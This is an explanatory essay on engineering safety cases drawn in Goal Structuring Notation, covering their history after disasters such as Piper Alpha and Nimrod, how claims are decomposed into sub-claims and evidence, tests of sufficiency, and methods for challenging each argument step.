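# Goal Structuring Notation Safety Cases and the Interrogation of Each Step of Their Arguments

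## What a safety case is and how Goal Structuring Notation draws one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of railways, offshore oil platforms and nuclear plants write safety cases to explain to regulators why their systems should be in service. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such an argument as a diagram, with a broad claim about the system at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes GSN as the most commonly used notation for safety arguments. The diagram shows each step of the reasoning separately, so a reader can question each one individually.

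Tim Kelly, whose work at the University of York shaped much of the notation, wrote in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003) that a safety case should present "a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument", and he explained the definition word by word. The system can be a network of pipes, a software configuration or a set of operating procedures. It has to be "acceptably" safe because absolute safety is unobtainable, so the safety case's author compares the system with a stated notion of tolerable risk. The argument also needs a context, since almost anything, even the ordinary house-brick Kelly gives as an example, is dangerous if used wrongly.

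Kelly also separated the argument from the evidence. An argument is unfounded without evidence, but a safety case also needs an argument to explain what the evidence shows. He had reviewed safety cases that contained hundreds of pages of technical analysis and almost no explanation of how it related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument. Kelly points out that a company can therefore have a document titled "Safety Case" that isn't a safety case.

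### The accidents behind the practice

Hawkins traces safety cases to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. John Rushby gives a fuller history in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015). After Windscale, the British nuclear industry began to write safety cases for its plant designs, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. The Flixborough explosion killed 28 people two years later. The new Health and Safety Executive then drafted rules that would have required hazardous sites to produce something very like a safety case. Before those rules became law, an accident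 at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin. The European Community based a directive on the British draft.

Offshore oil and gas stayed under an older system of work permits until the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade. The inquiry called for many other changes, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to safety cases.

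Under the older, prescriptive approach to regulation, an operator claimed safety by following the regulator's code. Rushby objects to relying on codes because they record past failures and do little to anticipate how a new kind of system might fail. A safety case instead requires the developer or operator to choose the evidence and justify the choice. However, the regulator then receives an argument that few other people have examined, and Rushby's main concern about custom-made cases is that such limited review may not overcome the tendency to look for confirmation.

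Hawkins lists rail, automotive, nuclear, aviation, medical, oil and gas, and defence among the industries that now use safety cases. The US Food and Drug Administration expects one from manufacturers seeking clearance for infusion pumps. Many authors prefer the wider term "assurance case", which also covers the same kind of argument about other properties, such as security. ISO (2025), the international standards body, uses that term in a specification for health software and gives GSN there as an example of a recognised structure.

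### Toulmin's model and the strength of a step

In the 1950s, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out a six-part model of argument, which Hawkins regards as the common foundation of all the safety argument notations. Suppose an engineer wants to show that the shut-off valve in a medical pump works. The claim is the conclusion that the valve will close on command. The data are the facts offered to support it, say that the valve closed on all 10,000 test commands. The warrant is the principle that links the data to the claim, here that a valve which always closes in realistic tests will also close in service. The backing is the support for the warrant, such as records from earlier pumps whose test results matched their performance in hospitals. The qualifier is how strongly the claim holds, such as "very probably". The rebuttal is the set of exceptions, here that the valve may stick if drug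 residue has built up inside it.

The valve argument is inductive. Its premises, if true, make the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, since the valve could still fail on the next command. In a deductive step the truth of the premises does guarantee the conclusion. Rushby writes the logical form of a single step as

p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c

where each p is a sub-claim or an item of evidence and c is the claim. An aircraft component offers a deductive example, adapted from one of his. The component is safe on the ground, safe in the air and safe in the transition between them, and there are no other modes of operation; therefore it is safe in every mode. If the engineer leaves out the premise about other modes, the guarantee disappears, although the argument may look much the same on a quick reading.

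Safety arguments are mostly inductive because evidence about real systems is incomplete. For instance, engineers cannot test every path through even a moderately sized program. Rushby adds that there is no generally accepted way to measure the strength of an inductive argument, so reviewers must rely largely on judgement to evaluate one.

Rushby also thinks Toulmin's influence on the field is unfortunate. In formal logic, one can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing anything about the subject. Toulmin was concerned with fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises at all, and he gave up this separation between logic and subject matter. Rushby wants safety arguments to keep it. Hawkins values Toulmin's model because an author following it assesses an argument, including its exceptions, in order to make it stronger. These positions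 seem compatible in practice, because a reviewer can check whether the premises would be enough if true, and then look for circumstances in which they fail.

Even a short step can be difficult to get right. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, lists objectives but gives no explicit argument for them, and Rushby tried to reconstruct part of the missing argument. His claim was that the high-level software requirements correctly represent the requirements of the wider system. This requires that everything in the system requirements appears correctly in the software requirements, and that the software requirements contain nothing the system does not call for. The title of one DO-178C objective suggests that it supplies the second premise, by tracing software requirements back to the system. But its detailed wording describes tracing from the system to the software, which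 would not reveal an unwanted extra function. Rushby says that trying to write the argument down revealed the mismatch.

### The elements of the notation

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) is the current definition of GSN. Volunteers maintain the standard in a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of people who work in system safety. Core GSN has six elements, shown here with examples from the standard.

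| Element | Shape | Function | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | States a claim | "System X can tolerate single component failures" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Describes how sub-claims support the claim above them | "Argument by appeal to elimination of all hazards" |
| Solution | Circle | Refers to an item of evidence | "Fault Tree for Hazard H1" |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Fixes the meaning or scope of a claim or strategy | "All identified system hazards" |
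| Assumption | Oval with the letter A | States something that the author leaves unsupported on purpose | "All credible hazards have been identified" |
| Justification | Oval with the letter J | Gives the reason for a claim or strategy | "Domain Standard 123 permits SIL apportionment approach" |

SIL, in the last row, stands for safety integrity level, a grade that determines how rigorously engineers must develop a component. A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy marks it as undeveloped, meaning the author has not yet taken that line of argument further.

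Two kinds of line join the elements. A "supported by" line has a solid arrowhead and points from a claim to its support. It can run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. It cannot run from a strategy to a solution, so every piece of evidence has to attach to a stated claim. An "in the context of" line has a hollow arrowhead and runs from a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. An element may have several parents, but the lines must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

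A useful diagram can have only a few nodes, like the one about an industrial press's control system that forms part of a larger figure in Kelly's paper. The rectangle at the top contains the claim that, once the press has passed its point of no return, only a component failure can make it close unintentionally. Two lines with solid arrowheads lead down from the rectangle to two circles. One circle refers to the cut sets of a fault tree, and the other to the results of tests aimed at the hazard. A fault tree traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes, and a cut set is a combination of causes sufficient to produce the event.

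The argument in the diagram is that the press cannot close by itself unless a component fails, because the analysts found no other cause and the testers did not produce one. A sceptical reader can now ask specific questions, such as whether the analysts considered errors in the software's commands as well as broken parts, and how closely the test conditions resembled those on the factory floor.

The two lines in this example form a single inference. The author asserts that the fault tree and the tests *together* establish the claim, and makes no assertion about either alone. The same rule applies where several strategies support one goal. In Kelly's full figure, the top claim is that the control system's logic is free of faults, and there are two strategies beneath it. One is to argue that the system meets all its safety requirements, and the other is to argue that the identified software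 hazards are absent. Under the rules of the standard, the claim needs both, though a newcomer might take them for alternatives.

A strategy helps the reader see why the sub-claims should be enough to support a goal, but it adds no claim of its own. If the author deletes the strategy's parallelogram and joins the goals directly, the argument's claims stay the same. Context or an assumption attached to a goal or strategy applies to the whole argument beneath that element, whereas a justification applies only to the element itself. An assumption near the top, such as the one that all credible hazards have been identified, can therefore affect many boxes in which it does not appear.

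The Safety-Critical Systems Club's GSN standard defines the link between a goal and its sub-goals as an assertion that the truth of the sub-goals "is sufficient to establish" the truth of the goal. Read literally, this would make every step deductive, but most steps in a real safety case are inductive. It is therefore sensible to treat each arrow as the author's opinion that the support is sufficient. The club cautions that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. Its example includes a primary protection system at integrity level 4 and a secondary one at level 2, and the club says a reader could reasonably question whether those levels suit the hazards. The author might then have to add a justification.

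### From York to the community standard

Before GSN, people wrote safety arguments in ordinary prose, often with so many cross-references that the reasoning was hard to follow. In a 1995 passage that Rushby quotes, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported that they had always needed to annotate industrial safety cases to "pull out" the argument.

The notation came from two research projects at York in the early 1990s, ASAM (A Safety Argument Manager) and its successor ASAM-II. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, the researchers first tried to apply Toulmin's model directly, but found that engineers in industry needed to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. So they combined Toulmin's ideas with software engineering methods that break a system's goals into smaller ones. Early users such as Rolls-Royce had promising results but applied the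 notation inconsistently. Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis gave the symbols clearer meanings and added a six-step method for building the diagrams. Users from industry and universities worked on a common standard from 2007 and issued version 1 in November 2011, followed by version 2 in January 2018 and version 3 in May 2021. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), the additions in version 3 included a notation for confidence arguments (separate arguments for trusting one element of the main argument) and another for recording challenges. In May 2026 the club's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) Standard* page still listed version 3 as the latest.

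Kelly's list of early applications includes the Eurofighter's avionics, submarine propulsion and the extension of London Underground's Jubilee line. The University of York later cited a report from Adelard, a London safety consultancy that sells software for drawing safety cases, that 75% of British military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case. The figure dates from about 2013, and York was using it to demonstrate the impact of its own research, but it suggests how far the notation had spread in defence.

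### Claims, Arguments, Evidence

Adelard also developed the other widely used notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A CAE claim corresponds closely to a GSN goal, an argument to a strategy, and evidence to a solution. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* makes the argument optional, as a strategy is in GSN, and allows definitions and scope to go inside the claim. A GSN author would usually draw a separate context box for these. CAE arrows run from the support up to the claim, the opposite direction from GSN arrows.

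Rushby sees a larger difference in emphasis. CAE authors put more effort into justifying each step, sometimes at length, while GSN authors rely more on the overall structure to convey the argument. The ready-made guidance for CAE therefore consists of "blocks" for single steps, with the conditions under which each is valid, while GSN has "patterns" for whole arguments or large parts of them. Rushby notes that the assumptions behind a pattern are harder to state because it covers more of the argument. He criticizes both notations for leaving some of their meaning undefined or up to the drawing tool.

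GSN and CAE are similar enough that most of a reviewer's findings about one should apply to the other. A missing sub-claim, or a test report that does not bear on the claim above it, weakens a case in either notation. However, a GSN case may include less of the author's reasoning, so the reviewer may have to ask for it.

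## How a claim is broken down into sub-claims and evidence

With Kelly's six-step method, an author builds an argument from the top down. Each pass through the steps produces one decomposition, which consists of a claim, a strategy for supporting it, the sub-claims that follow from the strategy, and the context that fixes what they all mean. The author then treats each sub-claim as a new claim and starts again, until every branch ends in evidence. The method appears, with advice on using it, in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). (SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club.)

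| Step | What the author starts with | What the author produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the claim | The safety objective, or a sub-claim from the level above | A single statement that is either true or false |
| 2. Fix the claim's context | The terms in the claim | Definitions, or references to documents that contain them |
| 3. Choose a strategy | The claim and its context | A short description of how narrower claims will support it |
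| 4. Fix the strategy's context | Any new terms in the strategy, and whatever it takes for granted | References, assumptions and justifications |
| 5. Elaborate the strategy | The strategy and the lists or documents it refers to | Sub-claims, each of which goes back to step 1 |
| 6. Identify the solution | A claim narrow enough to need no further argument | A reference to the evidence |

For each claim, the author carries out either step 5 or step 6. A common mistake in step 1 is to start with a claim that is too low in the argument. For example, the top claim might be that the machinery has interlocks, which are devices that stop a machine from running in an unsafe state. But the interlocks are a means to the real objective, which is to reduce the risk from some hazard. An argument that begins with the interlocks has no place to explain why they were the right protection.

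### The first level of the infusion pump's argument

Hawkins works through the first five steps for a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. His top claim is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". He stresses that the safety case's author states this claim to find out whether it holds, without assuming that it does.

In step 2, Hawkins attaches a context to each of three terms that a reader could misunderstand. "Infusion pump" means the pump described in a particular design document. "Routine use" means the use described in the user's guide. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a standard under which engineers keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

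The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, by contrast, allows an author to leave the last of these terms, "safe", undefined in the top claim, on the grounds that the argument underneath explains what the word means. This makes the first decomposition hard to criticise. If the sub-claims define "safe", a reader can't object that they fall short of it. Hawkins's definition gives the reader a standard to compare the sub-claims with, and a reader who thinks the standard is too weak can dispute it directly.

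Because the definition bases adequate safety on the risk from hazards, Hawkins's strategy in step 3 is to argue over each hazard in turn. The strategy introduces the phrase "identified credible hazards", so in step 4 he adds a context that limits the phrase to the hazards in the hazard log, the project's running record of them. Another context points to the log itself.

The three hazards in the log are hypoglycaemia (the patient's blood sugar falls below the safe minimum), hyperglycaemia (it rises above the safe maximum), and infection from using the pump. Step 5 therefore produces three sub-claims, one for each hazard, that the pump's designers have reduced the risk from that hazard as far as reasonably practicable.

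Each sub-claim would go through the same steps. An author working on hypoglycaemia might need a context for the safe minimum, and might split the claim by cause into one sub-claim about doses that are too large and another about doses given at the wrong time. Hawkins doesn't go to that level yet. He treats the first decomposition as a proposal, and his method requires the author to look for challenges to it before continuing.

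### Reaching the evidence

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group develops one branch of its example, an industrial press, down to the evidence. One hazard is that the press's drive machinery could trap an operator's hands. Two claims support the claim that this hazard is sufficiently mitigated: a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts, and the press halts safely if anyone tampers with the cage. The claim about the cage rests on a claim that the press's design provides adequate protection, which an inspection report supports. The claim about tampering still needs more argument. Branches of different lengths are normal, and there is no correct number of levels.

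If the author had put the cage directly under the claim that the press is acceptably safe, few readers would have seen the connection. The working group calls such a gap a "leap of faith" and recommends intermediate claims as stepping stones. In this argument, the intermediate claim about trapped hands shows what the cage is for.

The lowest claim on a branch should state exactly what the evidence shows. For example, a fault tree might support the claim that a hazardous failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a higher claim might state that this rate meets the requirement. A reader can then check separately whether the analysis establishes the figure and whether the figure is low enough. The reference to the evidence should point to the relevant section of the report, because a reader given only the title of a long document has to guess which part matters.

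Authors often discover at this point that the evidence falls short. If they can't find more, they have to weaken the lowest claim to fit what they have and check every claim above it. Suppose the insulin pump's developers had tested its dose limits only for adults. They would have to restrict the claim about dose limits to adults, and the top claim could no longer cover routine use by children.

Authors can also build the argument upwards from existing evidence, for instance when engineers have already tested a system without planning a safety case. The working group recommends this only for experienced authors and tells them to check, after adding each higher claim, whether the claims below are enough to support it. In its fault-tree example, an author who checks may notice that the argument also needs a claim about the analysts' competence, or a claim that no common cause could make several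 components fail together.

### Ways of splitting a claim

The author has the most freedom in step 3. The CAE blocks Rushby describes include splits by component, property, environment and configuration, and GSN authors split claims in similar ways. The table applies four common splits to an insulin pump.

| Split by | Typical sub-claims | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The risk from each identified hazard is as low as reasonably practicable | A hazard that nobody identified |
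| Component | The dosing mechanism, the software and the alarm are each safe | Harm from components interacting or failing together |
| Life-cycle phase | The engineers specified, designed, built and tested the pump properly | Whether the pump that resulted is safe |
| Requirement | The pump meets each of its safety requirements | A requirement that is wrong or absent |

A split by component is natural for engineers because separate teams often build the parts, but the author also needs a claim about how the components depend on one another. Suppose the pump's dosing mechanism and its alarm share a battery. The dosing mechanism may be acceptable because the alarm sounds if it stops, and the alarm because it rarely fails on its own. When the battery runs down, both stop and the patient gets no warning.

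Splitting a claim by life-cycle phase has a different weakness. *Assurance via Workflow+ Modelling and Conformance* (Diskin, Annable and colleagues, 2019) points out that process-based assurance is clear and practical but indirect. A regulator can always check whether the developers did everything the process prescribed, but a team can do all of it and still build something dangerous. The argument therefore needs a reason to believe that this process produces safe products of this kind.

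Splitting a safety claim by requirement can miss faults in the requirements themselves. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced some serious aeroplane incidents to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software, but none to software that failed to meet its requirements. In those cases, an argument that the software met each requirement would have been correct but would not have shown that the aircraft was safe.

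A split by hazard starts from the harm itself, so it is a sensible choice near the top of a safety case. Hawkins insists on this focus and allows into the core argument only claims with a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard. Other splits can be useful further down. A safety case can also combine splits, as the press example does with one strategy over hazards and another over compliance with safety standards. Standards often draw on accidents that happened elsewhere, so the second strategy may bring in a danger that the press's analysts overlooked. Combining splits helps less when they share a source. If the engineers derived the safety requirements from the hazard log, a hazard missing from the log will probably have no requirement either.

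### Whether the sub-claims are enough

One test applies to all these splits. It is Rushby's logical form for a single step, with the context added. With C for the claim, C₁ to Cₙ for the sub-claims and K for the context, including any assumptions, the decomposition passes if

C₁ AND C₂ AND … AND Cₙ AND K IMPLIES C.

To apply the test, a reader tries to describe a situation in which all the sub-claims and the context are true but the claim is false. If one exists, the decomposition is missing something. The test doesn't depend on whether the sub-claims are actually true, so an author can run it before anyone has gathered evidence. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2024) use essentially this condition in *PLACIDUS* to define a deductive safety case, in which every decomposition passes.

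The pump's first decomposition fails. Suppose the battery can overheat and burn the patient, and the hazard log omits this hazard. The developers may still have dealt with hypoglycaemia, hyperglycaemia and infection as well as anyone could, and the design document, user's guide and log may match their descriptions in the contexts. All three sub-claims would then be true, but the pump would not be adequately safe, because Hawkins's definition covers *all* hazards.

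The missing premise is that the log is complete. Let H be the set of all credible hazards in routine use, L the set of hazards in the log, and M(h) the statement that the risk from hazard h is as low as reasonably practicable. The three sub-claims establish M(h) for every h in L. The top claim requires M(h) for every h in H. The first implies the second if

H ⊆ L,

that is, if every credible hazard is in the log. It does no harm to the inference if the log also contains hazards that turn out not to be credible.

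This is easy to confuse with another completeness question, whether the argument has a sub-claim for every entry in the log. Diskin and colleagues found an error of this kind in the introductory example of version 2 of the GSN standard. The top claim in that example is that a control system is acceptably safe. Two claims sit beneath it. G2 is that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all *identified* hazards, and G3 concerns the development of the software. A strategy under G2 takes three hazards in turn, and the assumption that the developers have identified all the hazards is attached to that lower strategy.

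The lower step doesn't need the assumption. If the three hazards are the ones the developers identified, and they have dealt with each of them, then they have dealt with all the identified hazards, however many others exist. The assumption is necessary one level up, where the argument moves from identified hazards to safety. Diskin and colleagues write that step as

A1 ⇒ (G2 & G3 ⇒ G1),

where A1 is the assumption and G1 the top claim. Because a GSN assumption has no effect above the element it is attached to, the original diagram had no completeness premise at the step that depended on one. They moved the assumption up to repair it. They note that deleting the word "identified" from G2 would also work, because the lower step would then have to cover every hazard, and the assumption was already attached there.

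Although a misplaced oval in a tutorial is a small mistake, Diskin and colleagues say the example had been in the standard since the first version in 2011, and many of the standard's readers were presumably learning to write safety arguments from it. The sufficiency test would have exposed the problem if someone had applied it to the two steps separately.

A safety case author can draw the completeness premise as an assumption, as in that example. Elsewhere in the standard, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group draws it as a goal, "All relevant hazards are identified", next to a goal about meeting the requirements for each hazard. Hawkins puts the support for it in a separate confidence argument. Rushby argues that assumptions and sub-claims differ little in logic, because the claim above depends on the truth of both. But a goal or a confidence argument requires some evidence, while an assumption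 needs no support, which seems too lenient for a premise this important and doubtful.

### When completeness can be proved

A breakdown can be proved complete when people have fixed the contents of the set it covers. A reader can show that the pump's argument covers the hazard log by comparing its three sub-claims with the log's three entries. If a program stores its operating mode in a variable that can take only three values, its designers can prove that it has no fourth mode. Completeness can be proved in a similar way for arguments over the items in a parts list or the clauses of a requirements document.

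Such a proof covers only the description of the system. A design may have exactly three modes while the physical device can stick halfway between two of them. To support a claim about the device, a split by mode also needs evidence from inspecting and testing the device that it behaves as designed.

The set of hazards is not fixed in this way, because it depends on everything the system might encounter. Diskin and colleagues give the example of a modern car, which interacts with other cars, pedestrians, weather, road conditions and its driver. Analysts have limited time and a limited number of models and simulations, so any hazard analysis may be incomplete. Diskin and colleagues also argue that any proof of safety takes place inside some framework of assumptions and models. One cannot establish within that framework whether it matches reality, so it needs an external check, which relies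 on a framework of its own.

The author can still show that a hazard log is probably complete. Good reasons to trust it include a rigorous method for finding hazards, qualified people to carry it out and a thorough review of the results. Hawkins gives reasons like these for the pump, and adds a system for reporting new hazards once patients are using it. Long experience would be stronger evidence. Diskin and colleagues think one could be confident in a product's safety after enough units had been used for long enough in sufficiently varied conditions. But this evidence doesn't exist when a new system enters service, which is when the regulator usually has to decide.

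An author might try to avoid the difficulty by adding a fourth sub-claim, that the risk from *every other* hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The decomposition would then pass the sufficiency test, but it is hard to see what evidence could support the new sub-claim, since the developers would have to show that they had controlled hazards they couldn't name. The doubtful assumption is now a premise instead of part of the inference. This is some improvement, because the reader can see it in its own box, but it doesn't make the pump safer or give the regulator more reason to believe that it is safe.

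### The objection that GSN leaves the inference unstated

Some logicians object that GSN diagrams aren't really arguments. On their view, a diagram shows how someone has divided a goal into smaller goals, whereas an argument would also show how the truth of the smaller goals leads to the truth of the larger one. A standard exercise from requirements engineering illustrates the difference. The goal is that a train which is ready to depart eventually departs, and there are three sub-goals:

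1. If the train is ready and the signal is green, the train eventually departs.
2. If the train is ready, the signal eventually turns green.
3. If the train is ready, it stays ready at least until it departs.

A diagram would show the goal with three boxes beneath it. Suppose the train is ready now. The second sub-goal guarantees that the signal will later turn green, and the third guarantees that the train will either have departed by then or still be ready. If it is still ready, the first sub-goal guarantees that it will depart. A reader has to work through this reasoning to see why the third sub-goal matters. Without it, the doors might jam while the train was waiting, and the train would no longer be ready when the signal changed. A reader could easily find a diagram with only the first two boxes convincing.

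One reply is that GSN authors can already explain their inferences with strategies and justifications. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group compares a strategy to the note that a mathematician writes between two lines of working. In its example, the note is "Divide both sides by y", and it comes between these two equations:

3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y

3xy² + 2x²y + 5x = 17

The example supports the logicians more than it supports the reply. Dividing by y is valid only if y is not zero. If y is zero, the first equation is true for every value of x, but the second is true only when x is 17/5. The note correctly describes what the mathematician did but omits that condition. "Argument over all identified hazards" likewise omits the condition that the list of hazards is complete.

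A premise missing from a GSN argument has to go in a goal or an assumption, because strategies carry none of the logic. An author can therefore state the whole inference, but a diagram can follow all the drawing rules without doing so. The press example has no premise that its list of operating hazards is complete.

Diskin and colleagues go further. In the example they studied, one claim is supported by a calculation that a hazard's probability is below 10⁻⁶. The comparison is simple arithmetic, but concluding that the hazard is sufficiently mitigated depends on expert knowledge in a separate document on tolerable risk. They argue that GSN leaves many such relationships implicit and can create "a dangerous false sense of confidence". Their alternative, Workflow+, models the safety engineering process and its data in detail and derives the argument from the model. The errors they found are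 real, but they come from one short teaching example. They had not yet begun to build a tool for their method, so the paper can't show that engineers would make fewer mistakes with Workflow+.

Formal templates are a more rigorous way to show that a decomposition is sufficient. A template is a reusable decomposition with blanks for the details of a particular system. Murphy and colleagues represent templates in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof). They can then prove that every argument made from a template passes the sufficiency test, or that it passes if the details meet a stated condition.

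One of their templates, which they take from earlier work, splits a claim over a set. The claim is that every member of a set S has some property P. The author supplies smaller sets X₁ to Xₙ, and the template produces one sub-claim for each, that all its members have P. The sub-claims imply the claim if the smaller sets together cover the original one:

S ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ.

The paper prints this inclusion the other way round, which must be a slip, since the smaller sets could then leave out members of S. With the inclusion corrected, any member of S belongs to at least one of the smaller sets, so it has P by the sub-claim for that set.

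If S is the set of all credible hazards for the pump and each smaller set contains one hazard from the log, the condition is again that the log is complete. Lean can verify that the argument is valid *if* the condition holds, but it can't check whether the log is missing a hazard. An author using the template can no longer overlook the condition, because it is part of the theorem.

A second template from Murphy and colleagues covers model checking, in which a program searches a model of the system for violations of a specified property. It has four sub-claims: the model represents the system's behaviour, the specification correctly expresses the property, the search found no violation, and the search procedure is sound. If all four hold, the system has the property. The template is useful partly because it makes the author state the first two, which they might otherwise forget when the model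 checker finds no violation. In the paper's example, the claim that the model represents the system is still undeveloped, and supporting it would take knowledge of the real system.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that formalising arguments takes a lot of effort, and they expect the work to require a specialist in formal methods. Reusing a template spreads that effort across several safety cases, because the proof has to be done only once. They built part of a safety case for a family of medical devices to show that the approach is feasible, but they didn't measure how many faults the proofs would catch in cases that ordinary engineers write.

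Such proofs can cover only part of a safety case. Tests and expert opinions support a claim only inductively, so classical logic cannot prove the claim from them. Classical logic also has no way to withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives, as engineers must when a component fails in a way they had ruled out. Formal templates therefore work best at the upper levels of an argument, where the author divides a claim into cases. Somebody still has to judge whether the tests and opinions at the lower levels are good enough.

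## Questioning each decomposition while the safety case is being built

Kelly's six steps tell an author how to construct a decomposition, but they don't include looking for flaws in it. Hawkins extended the method so that the author questions each decomposition before building anything beneath it. He was responding to long-standing criticisms of safety cases, the harshest of which came from an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft.

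Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force plane, caught fire on 2 September 2006 during a routine mission over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributed the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. He had led the official inquiry and published its findings in October 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*.

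BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the inquiry's executive summary, in which Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that careful authors would have found serious fire risks from the hot duct and from a modification for air-to-air refuelling, and that this would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

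That assumption is a small argument that uses 30 years of flying as evidence that the aircraft was safe. In a speech that the Judiciary of England and Wales published as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave recalled that the RAF had used its Nimrods heavily from the late 1990s and that maintenance problems grew as the aircraft aged. Much of the good record therefore came from younger aircraft, so it was weaker evidence about the fleet in 2005 than it appeared. This weakness wasn't hard to find, but an author who already believes the conclusion has little reason to look for it.

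Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's view that safety cases are "about managing risk, not assuming safety". He also discusses the finding that when work on the Nimrod safety case began, the purpose of a safety case was clear but there was little practical advice on how to construct one. In *Nimrod Review*, a December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave noted that the Ministry of Defence had accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

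### Leveson's criticisms and York's reply

Nancy Leveson of MIT, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and other papers, has criticised the safety case approach as a whole. Hawkins identifies three main charges in her work:

- **Confirmation bias.** The author starts from the conclusion that the system is safe, looks for evidence that agrees and tends to ignore evidence that doesn't.
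- **After-the-fact assurance.** The author writes the safety case when the design is already complete. It can no longer influence the design, and there is more pressure to show that the system is safe.
- **Paperwork.** The organisation treats the safety case as a document it has to produce, and nobody uses it to make decisions.

The Nimrod's safety case seems to have suffered from all three, since it assessed an aircraft that had been in service for decades. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* reports that the inquiry cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. This is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's executive summary, in which Haddon-Cave describes the safety case as the best opportunity to find the aircraft's design flaws and complains that the work was done badly.

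Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson quotes this statement in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls it bold and says it drew particular attention to her paper. Comparing industries can't show much about safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any kind of regulation. The fall in British offshore accidents after Piper Alpha is a better comparison because it concerns a single industry, although operators made many other changes in the same years.

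Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, researchers at York, reply to critics in *Safety Cases*, a paper on the evidence for safety cases. They reject any criticism based on the assumption that engineers always write safety cases at the end of development, pointing out that York and Adelard had argued since the 1990s for making the safety case part of the design process. But they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection, that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety, and that critics have proposed credible alternatives, such as detailed standards for each industry. They think the useful question is whether safety cases work better than those alternatives, and under what conditions.

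Much of the criticism could still hold even if these replies are right. Engineers *should* perhaps write the safety case during development, as York's researchers say, but many organisations may still leave it until the end. Hawkins, one of the three, later acknowledged that some do.

### Stopping after each decomposition

Argument interrogation is the systematic questioning of every decomposition to find reasons why its claim might be false or unsupported. Other researchers have responded to the criticisms of safety cases with new notations and software. Hawkins thinks the existing notations are adequate and that the way people use them is the problem, so his method is a procedure for authors. It has six stages, and the author repeats the first four for every decomposition:

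1. Develop one decomposition with Kelly's six steps.
2. Look for challenges, which are stated reasons to doubt the claim, its context, the evidence or the link between them.
3. Choose an answer to each challenge.
4. Carry out the answers, and revise the decomposition if necessary.

The author then moves down one level and starts again. In stage 5, people who did not write the argument review it. Stage 6 is monitoring the argument and keeping it up to date throughout the system's life.

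Usually a reviewer looks for challenges after the author has finished the safety case. Hawkins objects that authors who expect somebody else to find the faults will concentrate on the arguments in favour. They are also more likely to describe the design as it is than to question it. If an author realises early that a plastic in the insulin pump could irritate patients' skin, the designers can choose another plastic at little cost. If a reviewer finds the same problem after production has started, the company may have to replace thousands of pumps, and its managers will be much keener to hear that the risk is acceptable.

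An author can record a challenge before there is any evidence for it, provided that such evidence might realistically appear later, and can withdraw the challenge if none does. Some decompositions may have no significant challenges. Hawkins considers this acceptable because checking for challenges increases confidence in the argument. The size of that increase depends on how thoroughly the author searched, which an empty list of challenges doesn't show. An author could show this by noting which elements they examined and what they considered.

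### Rebutting and undercutting challenges

Hawkins takes two types of challenge from the philosopher John Pollock. Let C be the claim and S the support that the author offers for it. A rebutting challenge is a reason to believe

NOT C.

An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that

S IMPLIES C.

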